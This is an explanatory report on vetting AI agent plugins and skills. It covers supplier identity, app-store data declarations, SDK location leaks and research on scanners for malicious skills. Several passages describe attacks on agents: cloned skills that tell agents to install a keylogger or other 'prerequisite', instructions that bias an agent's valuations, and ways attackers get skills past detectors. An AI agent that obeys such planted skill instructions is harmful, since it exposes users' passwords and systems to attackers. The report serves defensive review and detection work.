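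The cloned skills also misled the model about who the supplier was. Their instructions described the attacker's copy as the "only supported" way to install Paperclip and warned agents not to use the genuine package. A badge on a website offers no protection if the agent chooses where to get the software. The deployer has to list the permitted sources in the agent's settings, where a plugin's text cannot change them.

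### Who answers for a harmful plugin

When an honest company's plugin has a fault, the company should usually be held responsible. But a deployer that lost its passwords to karli-paperclip would struggle to hold the supplier responsible, because it knows the supplier only by a pseudonym.

The hub is easier to find and can protect many people at once. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the cloned skills and their repositories within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs. A hub can fairly be held responsible for failing to check names or act on reports, but it is harder to blame for harm that depends on access it never saw.

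A skill's access depends partly on the agent's maker, since no supplier or hub can correct an agent that does not isolate its skills. Unit 42, the security research team at Palo Alto Networks, observes that installing a skill in such an agent gives the skill complete control over the agent's identity. The skill can then act through accounts the agent is already logged in to.

The deployer chose the plugin and connected the agent to its files, so its position is closest to that of an app developer who uses an SDK. The stores' rule carries over reasonably well, and the deployer should answer to its customers and staff for what a plugin does through its agent, as if the deployer had done it itself. Customers and staff have no practical way to investigate a plugin's supplier.

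However, the deployer is even less able than an app developer to tell what third-party code will do, because a model decides how to use the plugin and a remote server may change without notice. The rule is fair only if hubs identify suppliers and pass on warnings, and agent makers provide access limits that work. It also suits organisations better than individuals, because someone who installs a skill at home is both deployer and victim, and making that person responsible would leave the victim to bear the loss.

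Within an organisation, responsibility can still disappear between the employee who asked for a plugin, the security team that scanned it and the manager who signed it off. A short record for each approval can prevent this by naming one owner. For the payroll office's spreadsheet plugin, it might read:

```
Plugin:         sheet-tidy, version 2.3.1
Supplier:       Example Software Ltd
Identity check: Followed the link from the company's own website;
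                the company confirmed the repository by phone
Fault contact:  The supplier's security desk
Approved for:   Payroll agent, working on copies of spreadsheets
Owner:          Head of payroll systems
Deputy:         Payroll systems analyst
Approved on:    4 December 2026
Review by:      4 March 2027
```

The owner receives any warnings about the plugin, decides whether the agent may keep using it, and has the authority to switch it off. The owner should be someone who understands the agent's work, advised by the security team. The identity check should start from a source that the plugin's supplier could not have written. For example, someone who started at the real Paperclip project's website would have reached paperclipai and had reason to question getpaperclipai.

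Each approval needs its own owner, even when two departments use the same plugin, because a plugin that is harmless when given copies of spreadsheets may be dangerous when given access to the bank account. If the owner leaves, the deputy takes over for a fixed period, after which the approval lapses unless a new owner has accepted it by name.

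## Comparing what a supplier declares with what its code does

After identifying who supplies a package, a reviewer checks its declaration, which is the supplier's statement of the data, permissions and actions the code needs. App stores have collected declarations for years, and researchers who compared thousands of them with what the apps do have found so many errors that a reviewer should treat a declaration as a list of claims to test.

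### What Google and Apple ask developers to declare

Every developer with an app on Google Play must fill in a Data safety form, even if the app collects nothing, and users can read the answers on the app's store page. Google defines collecting data as sending it off the device, and sharing as passing it to a third party. Data that an SDK sends off the device counts too, even if it goes straight to the SDK's supplier. For each type of data, the developer states whether the app collects or shares it, whether users can refuse, and what the data is for, such as analytics or advertising.

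Some transfers do not count as sharing. A developer does not have to list data that goes to a service provider acting on the developer's instructions, or data that users agreed to share after a prominent notice. The developer can therefore leave these transfers off the store page without breaking the rules.

If users would not expect a use of sensitive data, the developer must also tell them inside the app. Under Google's *User Data* policy, the notice must appear during normal use, immediately before the request for consent, and the app may not collect the data until the user actively agrees. Closing the notice does not count as agreement. For a mapping SDK, Google suggests telling users that the app shares their location with a third party to fetch map images. When an SDK collects sensitive data by default, Google can demand evidence that the app meets these rules, normally within two weeks.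 The policy also covers third-party AI services that an app uses.

Apple puts a similar privacy label on each app's page in its store, and Apple's *About privacy information on the App Store* tells users that developers supply the information themselves. But the two stores define their terms differently, as Apple's *App privacy details on the App Store* shows for location:

| | Google's Data safety form | Apple's privacy label |
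|---|---|---|
| Precise location | Places the user within an area smaller than 3 square kilometres | Latitude and longitude to three or more decimal places |
| Location sent to a server, used once and discarded | Declared on the form but not shown to users | Not declared |
| Location that stays on the device | Not declared | Not declared |

Apple also asks SDK suppliers for their own declaration, the privacy manifest, which lists the data the SDK collects, the purposes, and any internet domains it uses for tracking. Xcode can combine the manifests in an app into one report, which helps the developer fill in the label, according to Apple's *Get started with privacy manifests*. If the user has not allowed tracking, connections to the listed domains fail, as Apple's *Privacy manifest files* explains. A supplier can avoid this block by leaving a domain off its list.

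The manifest must also give reasons for using certain system functions that could help identify a phone. One returns the time since the phone last restarted. Apps need this for timers, but combined with a few other signals it can single out a phone. Apple's *Describing use of required reason API* requires developers to choose from a list of approved reasons, and since May 2024 Apple has refused apps that give none.

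Apple can easily check that a reason is present, but the reason may still be false. Mysk's *Does Apple’s Required Reason API Thwart Device Fingerprinting?* (2024) examined the network traffic of popular apps that had been updated after the rule took effect. Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Spotify and Google Chrome all sent the time since the phone last restarted off the device, although each had declared a reason that forbids this. The test does not show what the companies did with the figure, and the apps may have changed since.

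### One location, from the SDK to the store page

In August 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, published an investigation of advertising SDKs that share users' location by default. EFF staff read the developer documentation of dozens of SDKs and singled out four. If an app has permission to use the phone's location, these SDKs also use it for advertising unless the developer turns this off.

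| SDK | Reach claimed by the supplier | What the supplier tells developers |
|---|---|---|
| InMobi | Over 2 billion users | Adverts with location data usually earn more |
| BidMachine | Over 600 million users | The SDK can track location automatically "to serve better ads" |
| HyBid (Verve) | Over 1.5 billion users | Location tracking is on by default |
| Petal Ads (Huawei) | Over 85,000 apps | Location permission can raise an app's income |

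EFF then tested two Android apps that contain BidMachine's SDK: QR Scanner, with more than 50 million downloads, and GPS Speedometer, with more than 10 million. It routed a test phone's traffic through a computer running mitmproxy, a program that decrypts and records network requests. Where necessary, it also used a tool called Frida to alter the running app and make its traffic readable. Both apps sent precise coordinates to BidMachine.

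The location data and the declarations about it passed through several hands:

1. The user lets the app see the phone's location, and Android gives the SDK the same access.
2. The SDK sends the precise coordinates to BidMachine.
3. BidMachine's guidance for Google's form told developers that the SDK collected only coarse location.
4. The developer fills in the form. Anyone relying on BidMachine's guidance would have declared approximate location at most.
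5. Google displays the answers. Neither app's page listed any location data among the types it might share.

BidMachine misdescribed its SDK, and the app developers made a separate error by leaving out even the coarse location that BidMachine admitted collecting. The exceptions for sharing probably don't excuse these errors. Neither app showed a notice or asked for consent before sending the coordinates, and an advertising company that uses location for its own auctions is hard to describe as merely following the developer's instructions. Google says its review process is "not designed to verify the accuracy and completeness" of the form, so an ordinary review is unlikely to catch such errors.

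BidMachine corrected its guidance within days of hearing from EFF, but it kept the default, and its revised settings page still did not explain how to turn location collection off. It replied that it could not obtain location without the user's permission, and that app publishers were responsible for permission and consent. The first point is true but does not answer the objection, because someone who lets a speedometer app measure their speed has not obviously agreed to send their position to an advertising company.

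Verve replied that HyBid does not use GPS and makes the location less exact before processing it. EFF confirmed this from HyBid's public source code, which rounds coordinates to two decimal places. The rounded coordinates can still place a user within an area of about 1.3 square kilometres. They would count as precise on Google's form and coarse on Apple's label, so even a careful supplier could mislead developers by copying an answer from one store to the other. EFF reports no reply from InMobi, Huawei or the developers of the two apps.

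EFF's traffic test covers one SDK in two apps, and its findings about the other three suppliers rest mainly on their documents. It also shows only the first transfer. No test on the phone can reveal whom BidMachine passes the coordinates to, although companies that sell location data have obtained it through advertising auctions. (Apple and Google banned the SDK of one location broker, X-Mode, in 2020.)

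### How often declarations are wrong

Larger studies suggest that these errors are common. In *AVP-Inspect*, Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues (2026) tested 324 apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset. They built a device that imitated a Bluetooth mouse to explore each app automatically for 20 minutes, then compared the resulting traffic with the app's privacy policy, label and manifest. In 188 apps (58%), they found at least one transfer of sensitive data without proper disclosure. SDKs accounted for most of these transfers.

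In a check on 50 apps, the automatic method found 151 of the 157 violations that people had found by hand. It could still miss data that an app sends only after a week's use. Some of the apparent mismatches with labels may also be allowed, because Apple's label covers only data that someone keeps after answering a request, and network traffic does not show how long a server keeps data.

In a study cited in *PrivPRISM* (Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues, 2026), Arkalakis and colleagues ran nearly 5,000 Android apps and found that 81% misrepresented their data practices in the Data safety section. Silva and colleagues compared the Data safety forms of 7,770 popular Android games with the games' privacy policies and found discrepancies in nearly 53%. They also looked in the games' code for places where it might request sensitive data, such as location or financial details. The privacy policies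 covered 66.8% of these potential requests, and the Data safety forms only 36.4%.

The last figure does not measure how often the forms are wrong, because code that could request data may never run, and data that stays on the phone need not appear on the form. A conflict between a form and a policy also does not show which is wrong, particularly since 64.9% of the games used a policy written for more than one app. The traffic studies are better evidence of what apps send.

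The suppliers' own documents are unreliable too. *Assessing Privacy Compliance of Android Third-Party SDKs* (Meng, Yan and colleagues, 2024) examined 158 widely used SDKs and found that more than 30% had no privacy policy. Of those that did, 37% collected too much data, and 88% falsely claimed access to sensitive data. Suppliers have an incentive to over-declare, because nobody can accuse them of hiding something they have listed, but a long list of things the code never does doesn't help the reviewer.

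Many wrong answers are probably honest mistakes. *Disclosure Divergence* (2026) describes earlier research in which researchers watched developers fill in Apple's labels. The developers often misunderstood the terms or were unsure what they had to disclose. A mismatch is a good reason to hold up an approval, but it does not prove that the supplier meant to deceive.

### What plugins declare today

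Plugins have no cross-agent equivalent of the Data safety form, so reviewers have to piece together a declaration from the skill's metadata, the account permissions the plugin requests, and the labels on its tools.

A skill's metadata contains very little about data. Besides the required name and description, an optional free-text field can mention that the skill needs network access. In another optional field, still experimental, the supplier can list tools that it asks the host to let the skill use without further approval. The skill may also use tools that are not listed, although a reviewer could easily mistake the list for a complete one.

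Account permissions are more informative because the company that runs the account enforces them. A plugin with permission only to read a mailbox cannot delete messages from it. But permissions are often broader than the task requires. In Gmail, for example, the permission to write drafts also allows a plugin to send them. And a reviewer cannot tell from a permission to read mail whether the plugin will copy messages to its supplier.

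MCP lets a tool server attach labels, called annotations, to each tool. Four of them are yes-or-no hints:

| Annotation | Meaning if true | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not change anything | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect | False |
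| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems, such as the web | True |

By default, a host should assume that an unlabelled tool can destroy data. A dishonest supplier would therefore want to label a tool read-only, especially for agents such as Claude that can run read-only tools without asking for permission each time.

The MCP specification says hosts must treat annotations, like tool descriptions, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and it leaves hosts to decide which servers to trust. A reviewer who is still deciding whether to trust a server therefore cannot use its annotations as evidence. Annotations are useful once somebody has tested them, or when an organisation runs the server itself.

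A tool accurately labelled read-only may still not be private. A search tool that changes nothing still sends the user's search terms to the supplier. None of the four hints covers what data a tool receives, where that data goes or how long anyone keeps it.

### A declaration form for plugins

Google publishes an optional format in which SDK suppliers can tell app developers what data the SDK accesses, whether it leaves the device, why, and who else receives it. Plugin suppliers could answer similar questions and also state what the agent can do and which other plugins it needs.

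Suppose the payroll office wants a plugin called expense-check. It is a skill that reads emailed receipts and drafts replies to staff, with a tool server that converts foreign currencies. A completed form might look like this:

| Line | The supplier's answer | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Data read | Messages and attachments in the "Receipts" folder | Put dummy messages with distinctive text in other folders. Check whether that text reaches the model's context. |
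| Data sent | The amount, currency and date of each receipt | Put made-up names and bank details in the receipts. Search the recorded tool calls and decrypted traffic for them. |
| Destinations | rates.example.com, run by the supplier | Record every domain contacted. Then block all but the declared one and see whether the plugin still works. |
| Actions | Writes draft replies; never sends or deletes mail | Compare the test mailbox before and after each task, including the sent and deleted folders. |
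| Credentials | None of its own; uses the mail plugin's login | Put dummy passwords and access keys on the test machine. Watch for any attempt to read or use them. |
| Other plugins needed | One mail plugin, named with its version | Install both on a clean machine. Note anything else that expense-check downloads or asks the agent to install. |

The last test would have exposed the program that the cloned Paperclip skills had agents download.

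Testers should run the plugin's ordinary tasks and also tasks that should make it stop, such as processing a receipt with no amount. If the plugin offers a choice about data collection, they need to test both answers. In *Investigating Data Flows from Android Games*, Borcsiczky, Moog and Nelson (2026) recorded the traffic of 50 puzzle games and tried privacy measures on some of them. Refusing consent or opting out had inconsistent effects, and sometimes outgoing traffic increased.

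If expense-check does something its supplier has not declared, the reviewer should reject the plugin until the supplier corrects the code or the form. If the supplier has declared something that no test or plausible task requires, the reviewer should ask the supplier to remove that declaration and any permission that goes with it. Otherwise suppliers will learn to tick every box, as many SDK suppliers seem to have done.

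A hub could run most of these tests once for everyone, using dummy accounts. The deployer would repeat only those that depend on its own setup, mainly the tests for data read and credentials. Neither the hub nor the deployer can see what happens to the data after it reaches rates.example.com, so they depend on a contract or an audit of the supplier, much as app stores do with an advertising company's servers.

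### When the model chooses what to send

SDK suppliers already have trouble describing how data is used when that depends on the app. Google notes that an IP address might serve to infer a location or identify a device, depending on how a developer uses the SDK. The developer can find out which applies by examining the finished app, but with a plugin, the model may select what to send on each call.

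Expense-check's currency tool might have three inputs: a number, a currency code and a date. The supplier can then state fairly precisely what it will receive, because the server can reject anything else. But if the tool has a single text input called "details", the same supplier code could receive only the amount and currency, or the whole receipt, with the employee's home address and a list of medicines, depending on what the model sends.

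When an app has a general text box, Apple requires the developer to declare "Other User Content" but not to list everything a user might type. If the app asks for something specific, such as an email address, the developer must declare that. This rule is reasonable for apps because users can see what they are typing. It works badly for agents, because the model fills in the box and the user may never see what it wrote.

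A supplier whose plugin accepts free text should therefore declare the worst case, which is that the plugin could receive any text available to the model. This is accurate but not very helpful, since the same would be true of thousands of plugins. It is better to replace free text with narrow inputs wherever the task allows. When a task needs free text, as translation does, the host can show the user the text before sending it, though people will tire of checking every call.

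Testing can show how often the model sends too much, but it cannot prove that it never will. If testers run 300 varied requests and the dummy bank details never leave the agent, a standard statistical rule gives a rough upper limit for the true rate, with 95% confidence:

```
upper limit = 3 / number of clean runs = 3 / 300 = 1%
```

Even with this test result, an office that used the plugin 2,000 times a month could leak bank details up to 20 times a month. The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble the office's real ones and that the runs are independent. It applies only to the model that the testers used, so a deployer that switches its agent to a new model needs to run the data tests again, even if the supplier has not changed the plugin.

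## Scanning packages before publication

Testing a declaration properly means running the plugin, and hubs receive too many submissions to do that by hand for each one. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that daily skill submissions to the major platforms rose from under 50 to over 500 within weeks. Hubs therefore rely on detectors, automated scanners that give a security verdict on each package. Detectors differ widely in what they catch and how often they raise false alarms.

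### Reading, running and matching

Static analysis examines a package without running it. With an SDK, the scanner unpacks the app's compiled code and looks for fragments of known malware, suspicious web addresses and calls to sensitive functions. A more thorough scanner also traces data through the code, for example from the line that reads the phone's contacts to the line that sends something over the network. Scanners for skills analyze their scripts in the same way and also search the written instructions for suspicious phrases.

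Rule-based scans are fast. Yang and colleagues timed four of them at between 0.05 and 25 seconds per skill. Static rules catch known malware and careless mistakes, such as a password left in a file. They miss code that is downloaded later from a server, and they can't distinguish a script that reads a password to steal it from one that reads it to log in.

Dynamic analysis runs the package in an isolated test environment and records what it does. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, combined both methods to look for malicious skills on two hubs, skills.rest and SkillsMP:

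1. They collected 98,380 skills in January 2026. Static rules and a language model picked out 4,287 as suspicious.
2. They ran each of these several times in a sealed container that held fake passwords and keys, with a limit of 60 seconds.
3. They recorded network connections, file changes and commands. In 762 cases the skill did something that needed explaining, such as sending a fake key to an outside address.
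4. Two researchers independently reviewed all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious. Most of the others were legitimate tools, such as password managers and programs for security testing.

Seeing a skill send a fake key to a stranger's server is much stronger evidence of malice than finding code that might do so. But dynamic analysis covers only what happens during the test. The researchers re-examined 413 suspicious skills that they had not confirmed as malicious and found that 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired in the time allowed. File and network logs also reveal little about attacks that change what the model writes, such as an instruction to give biased advice.

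Matching looks for components that have already been identified. When a developer builds an Android app, Google's build tools normally attach a file that lists the app's code libraries and their versions. Once Google knows that a version of an SDK is faulty, it can use these lists to find other apps that contain it, without analysing their code. Matching cannot find undiscovered faults. It also misses SDKs that a developer copied into the app by hand, and developers can choose to leave the list out.

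Skills have no equivalent list, but a hub can compare their files. Guo, Jia and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub. When Yang and colleagues removed the exact duplicates, only 193 remained.

The SpinOk SDK shows how malicious code can pass a store's checks. In May 2023 the antivirus company Doctor Web reported that this advertising SDK, which offered mini-games and prize draws, could also search a phone for files, send them to a remote server, and read or replace the contents of the clipboard. Doctor Web found it in 101 apps on Google Play with more than 421 million downloads in total. The SDK sent readings from the phone's sensors to its server, and such readings can reveal whether the code is running on a real phone or in a test environment. Part of its behaviour also came from web pages that the server supplied later, which no scan of the app file could have examined.

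### ClawHavoc and the scanning that followed

In early February 2026, the security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) is written in the voice of Alex, an OpenClaw agent that helped the researcher Oren Yomtov with the audit. According to SC Media, 335 of the 341 malicious skills seemed to belong to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc.

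The ClawHavoc skills told users to install a "prerequisite". On Windows this was a keylogger, a program that records what someone types. On macOS it was a script that fetched and ran more code. The harmful program was never in the skill's folder, so a scanner that checked only the submitted files had little to find. By 16 February ClawHub had grown to over 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious skills had risen to 824, with some of the new ones posing as security scanners.

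ClawHub then began to scan what it listed. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March ClawHub was using two detectors: VirusTotal, which runs files past about seventy antivirus engines, and its own detector based on a language model. According to *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), this scan takes place after publication, so people can install a skill before it has been scanned.

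By the end of May, ClawHub checked each skill before listing it. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes three scanners that examined each skill: VirusTotal, a set of static rules, and NVIDIA's skillspector. A language model then used their results and information about the skill's origin to classify the skill as clean, suspicious or malicious. ClawHub has since added Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard.

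Scanning has not kept malicious skills off hubs. *MalSkills* (2026) tested a new detector on Wild-Skills-150K, a collection of skills from seven hubs. The detector flagged 620 skills, and two researchers confirmed 400 of them as malicious. All seven hubs had malicious skills, including ClawHub and skills.sh, which were already scanning.

### How six detectors decide

Yang and colleagues compared six detectors, four that hubs use and two that volunteers publish, on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills from seven datasets. Two of the datasets came from real hubs, and researchers had constructed the other five. The detectors that need a language model ran with three different models, Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.4.

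The table shows each detector's result with the model that gave it the highest F1, a score that combines the share of malicious skills caught with the share of flagged skills that are malicious.

| Detector | How it reaches a verdict | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | Matches fixed rules and grades each match; blocks if the overall verdict is malicious | 92.6% | 0% |
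| skillscan-security (volunteer) | Matches rules, including combinations such as reading a secret and then using the network; blocks on certain rules or a high total score | 14.9% | 50.4% |
| skill-scanner (Cisco) | Adds a model's findings to those from its rules; blocks on any finding graded high or critical | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| skillspector (NVIDIA) | Combines rules with three specialised model checks, then has a model discard findings it can't confirm; blocks on a high total score | 5.8% | 22.2% |
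| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | An agent explores the files, audits them and reviews its own findings; each finding lowers a score of 100, and the researchers counted 60 or less as a block | 13.9% | 8.5% |
| skill-vetter (volunteer) | A skill that guides a coding agent through a review; blocks if the agent concludes "do not install" | 7.0% | 6.3% |

The best scanner overall was skill-vetter with Qwen3.6, but none of the hubs in the study runs it. Cisco's skill-scanner was the best of those that hubs use. ClawHub's own rules never flagged a harmless skill, but they caught only 66 of the 886 malicious ones.

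Adding a language model usually helped, and the kind of errors a detector made depended on how it used the model. In skill-scanner, the model can add findings but not remove any. Adding Qwen3.6 cut the share of malicious skills that skill-scanner missed from 63.9% to 4.9%, but raised false alarms from 12.0% to 17.8%. In skillspector, the model can also discard findings. Adding Qwen3.6 cut false alarms from 17.3% to 7.0%, but skillspector still missed 31.3% of malicious skills.

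A more expensive model was not always more accurate. At the prices Yang and colleagues used, running skill-vetter on the 85,130 skills they found on ClawHub would cost about $99 with Qwen3.6 and $43,000 with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 caught slightly more malicious skills but flagged 30.8% of the harmless ones, nearly five times as many as Qwen3.6.

Verdicts on individual skills can also change from one run to the next. Yang and colleagues scanned the same skills three times with Qwen3.6. In one of the datasets from real hubs, AI-Infra-Guard changed its verdict on 64.3% of the skills and skillspector on 57.4%. The scanners' overall scores varied much less, so a hub that tracks only average accuracy might not notice these changes. Hubs should keep every verdict on a skill, so that a chance pass doesn't replace an earlier warning.

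### Why detectors make mistakes

Most false alarms occurred because detectors flagged an action without accounting for its purpose. Yang and colleagues examined 2,790 findings behind wrongly blocked skills. In 36% of them, the detector had flagged the use of passwords, settings or other local data. One such skill, clawcall, makes phone calls on the user's behalf. A detector blocked it for sending an access key to ClawCall, the service that had issued the key.

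Another 19% concerned code that an attacker might exploit, but an attacker's input could reach an unsafe operation in only 1% of those cases. In 10%, ordinary instructions resembled prompt injection. One skill included the instruction "do not ask the user for permission to proceed to phase 3", which moved a task to its next stage. Detectors also blocked skills because they couldn't inspect all the files, which is a reason to look again but not a sign of malice.

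When rule-based scans missed a malicious skill, they had usually failed to detect the attack, because either no rule covered it or it was written in plain prose. Detectors that use a language model detected the attack but let the skill through anyway in 64.3% to 90.4% of their misses, depending on the detector. In 92 of its 177 misses, skill-vetter identified the malicious instructions but dismissed them because the package contained no code to carry them out. The ClawHavoc skills worked this way, with the harmful program kept outside the package. AI-Infra-Guard detected a skill's instructions to bias the agent's valuations of companies but dismissed them as a compliance matter.

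Attackers also design skills to get past scanners. Yang and colleagues sort the techniques that other researchers have described into three classes. Attackers may present a harmful step as a normal part of the work, hide it in a kind of file that detectors overlook, or divide it among several skills that each seem harmless. A detector that examines one skill at a time can easily miss a divided attack. SkillProbe is designed to find such attacks by analyzing what a skill could do in combination with others.

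Yang and colleagues then added guidance to skill-vetter's instructions, telling it not to dismiss an attack for lack of code and not to treat normal logins as theft. On 300 new skills from MalSkillBench, half of them harmless, the guidance cut average false alarms with GPT-5.4 from 66 to 9 and average misses from 11 to 6. It did not reduce misses on another benchmark, SkillSafetyBench, where the attacks were of a different kind. Skill-vetter with Qwen3.6, which had missed only 7.0% in the main comparison, missed about 109 of the 154 malicious skills there (71%) without the guidance and 114 with it.

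MalSkillBench's results support the same conclusion. To cover attacks that are rare on real hubs, MalSkillBench used a language model to plant attacks in harmless skills, ran each result in a sandbox, and kept the 3,214 that passed its checks. It combined these with the 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and 27 from detectors' own test files, for a total of 3,944. VirusTotal caught 87.9% of the malicious skills from ClawHub but only 21.6% of the whole set.

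VirusTotal was well suited to the ClawHub skills because 86.6% of them delivered conventional malware. It caught 99.3% of those, but only 9.1% of the skills that stole passwords. Sentry's detector was the most sensitive of those made for skills. It caught 98.4% of all the malicious skills but also flagged 937 of 4,000 harmless ones. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of attacks in code and 74.8% of those in instructions.

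Existing tools for related problems did not reliably distinguish malicious skills from harmless ones. Guo, Jia and colleagues tried five scanners made for software packages and six made to detect prompt injection. Some missed most of the malicious skills, while others flagged nearly everything. One of the prompt-injection tools flagged all 4,000 harmless skills.

### When detectors disagree

Detectors rarely agree, so a hub would struggle to settle doubtful cases by running several and trusting their agreement. Koc and colleagues, who work for OpenClaw and NVIDIA, compared the results of ClawHub's three scanners on 67,453 skills. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of these, but all three flagged only 468. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by just one scanner.

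The scanners disagree because VirusTotal mostly finds known malware, whereas skillspector finds skills that have more access than they need or functions they do not explain. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub finally judged malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and skillspector only 14. Of the 25,504 that ClawHub judged suspicious, skillspector had flagged 75.3% and VirusTotal 12.7%. A hub that acted only when both scanners flagged a skill would miss most of what each is good at finding.

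A skillspector warning can be accurate without being a reason to refuse a skill. A skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer received skillspector's maximum risk score of 100 because it uses an existing login. It uses that login openly, and ClawHub judged the skill clean.

These figures measure agreement, not accuracy. ClawHub's verdicts come from a language model, which may share the biases of the model inside skillspector. In 50 of the 206 malicious cases, no scanner raised an alarm, and ClawHub relied on other information, such as the skill's origin. Koc and colleagues want people to review the disputed cases and plan a version of their data with human labels.

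Holzbauer and colleagues found similar disagreement on skills.sh. Of 27,111 skills that five detectors had all scanned, at least one detector flagged 8,402 and all five flagged 33. Across skills.sh and ClawHub, individual detectors failed between 3.8% and 41.9% of skills.

The researchers suspected that many of these alarms came from examining skills in isolation. Most skills on skills.sh belong to larger software projects on GitHub, and the rest of a project can show why a skill needs a password or runs a command. They had a language model compare a sample of skills that two detectors had both flagged with the documentation and code of each skill's project. Of 2,887 cases, only 15 (0.52%) still seemed suspicious. Two people checked 18 of the projects by hand and judged all of them harmless.

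The check costs about one cent per skill, so a hub can afford it. It is good at explaining false alarms but less reliable as proof of safety. The model read at most three code files from each project, and the sample excluded ClawHub because its skills had no project to compare them with. An attacker can also supply a convincing project. The cloned Paperclip skills came with a full copy of the genuine project, so this check might well have cleared them.

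### How many skills are malicious?

Published estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from about 17% to less than 0.2%. The highest, from the security company Bitdefender, dates from OpenClaw's first weeks, and Unit 42 cites it in an account of early attacks on ClawHub. Researchers at Snyk, another security company, found a lower share in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026). They confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand, or about 1.9% of the 3,984 that Guo, Jia and colleagues say were scanned.

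| Source | Skills examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender, cited by Unit 42 | OpenClaw skills, early 2026 | Skills with malicious payloads | About 17% |
| Koi, first count | 2,857 on ClawHub, February 2026 | Skills that Koi judged malicious | 11.9% |
| Koi, updated count | Over 10,700 on ClawHub, 16 February 2026 | The same | About 7.7% |
| Snyk | 3,984, early 2026 | Skills confirmed by hand, including copies | 1.9% |
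| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 on ClawHub, May 2026 | ClawHub's automated verdict of malicious | 0.31% |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 on seven hubs, early 2026 | Flagged skills confirmed by hand | 0.27% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 on skills.rest and SkillsMP, January 2026 | Skills seen misbehaving and confirmed by hand | 0.16% |
| The same skills, relabelled by Yang and colleagues | 98,380 | Skills with clear malicious intent | 0.10% |

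The highest shares of malicious skills come from ClawHub when it was small and under attack. A few hundred malicious uploads are a much larger share of 2,857 skills than of 67,453. ClawHub had also begun scanning by May, and its count covers only skills still available.

Copies also affect counts of malicious skills. Liu, Chen and colleagues traced 85 of the 157 malicious skills they studied to one attacker, who had used a single template to imitate 85 different brands. Two accounts published 81% of the 703 ClawHub skills in MalSkillBench. Snyk's researchers counted each copy separately. Counting attackers instead of skills would give much smaller numbers.

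The studies also differ in their standard of proof. Liu, Chen and colleagues required evidence from a test run, so they call their count of 157 a lower bound. In their sample of 413 unconfirmed skills, 1.9% were attacks that the test had missed. If the same rate held for all 4,130 unconfirmed skills, there would be about 78 more. Yang and colleagues relabelled by intent, which cut the number to 95. Snyk's researchers did not have time to review everything they had flagged.

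Much larger figures are usually counts of warnings. ClawHub's scanners classed 46.8% of its skills as suspicious in March, according to Holzbauer and colleagues. Guo, Chen and colleagues report that over 90% of the popular skills they audited failed. The 26.1% reported by Liu, Wang and colleagues includes careless code as well as malicious code.

A reasonable working estimate is that 0.1% to 0.3% of skills on a large hub are malicious when no attack campaign is under way. On a new hub with little checking, the share could be a hundred times higher for a few weeks. The risk to a user also depends on how often people install the malicious skills.

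### What a flag means on a full hub

When malicious skills are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that ClawHub's 85,130 skills include malicious ones at the rate Liu, Chen and colleagues found, and that the hub runs the best detector in Yang and colleagues' comparison:

```
malicious skills      = 85,130 × 157 / 98,380  ≈ 136
caught                = 136 × 93.0%            ≈ 126
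harmless but flagged  = (85,130 − 136) × 6.3%  ≈ 5,355
share of flags right  = 126 / (126 + 5,355)    ≈ 2.3%
```

With the 95 cases that survived relabelling, the hub would hold about 82 malicious skills. The detector would catch 76 of them and wrongly flag 5,358 harmless skills, so 1.4% of its flags would be correct. Cisco's detector would catch three more of the 136 but wrongly flag about 15,100 harmless skills, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

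In the comparison, 95.7% of skill-vetter's flags were right. The same detector's flags would be right less often on the imagined hub because only 0.16% of the skills there are malicious, compared with 60% of the test skills.

The calculation assumes that ClawHub has the same share of malicious skills as the two hubs that Liu, Chen and colleagues studied. With ClawHub's own figure of 0.31%, about 4% of flags would be correct. With the 11.9% that Koi found in February, 67% would be. The same detector can therefore be very useful during an attack and mostly a nuisance a few months later.

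It also assumes that the error rates from the test apply to the hub, which may not be true. Researchers built most of the malicious test skills, and the result on SkillSafetyBench shows how far the miss rate can rise with unfamiliar attacks. Some of the harmless test skills were unusually hard to classify, since earlier researchers had labelled them malicious, so false alarms might be less common on a real hub. The test also left out skills that were risky or of uncertain intent. A real hub has many of these, and flagging one may be useful even if it is not malicious.

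A detector that flags fewer skills can have a much lower share of false alarms. The MalSkills detector flagged just 620 of about 150,000 skills. About 65% of those were malicious, even though the malicious skills it found made up only 0.27% of the collection. Nobody knows how many it missed, because the researchers reviewed only the skills it had flagged.

A deployer can often reject a plugin because of a bad label and lose little, but a hub that blocked 5,355 harmless skills would shut out thousands of honest suppliers.

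### Blocking, reviewing and measuring misses

A hub should block a package automatically only when the evidence is specific and rarely wrong. It can send other flagged packages to a person before listing them:

1. Block exact copies of packages that a person has already confirmed as malicious. Block files that contain identified malware and packages that contact a server known from an earlier attack. Let the supplier appeal.
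2. Hold a package for review if any detector reports a serious finding, even if a model later dismisses it. Hold it as well if the detector could not read every file, or if the instructions require software from outside the package.
3. Start with the packages that could do most harm, such as those that handle money or passwords. Group near-identical packages so that one decision covers them all.
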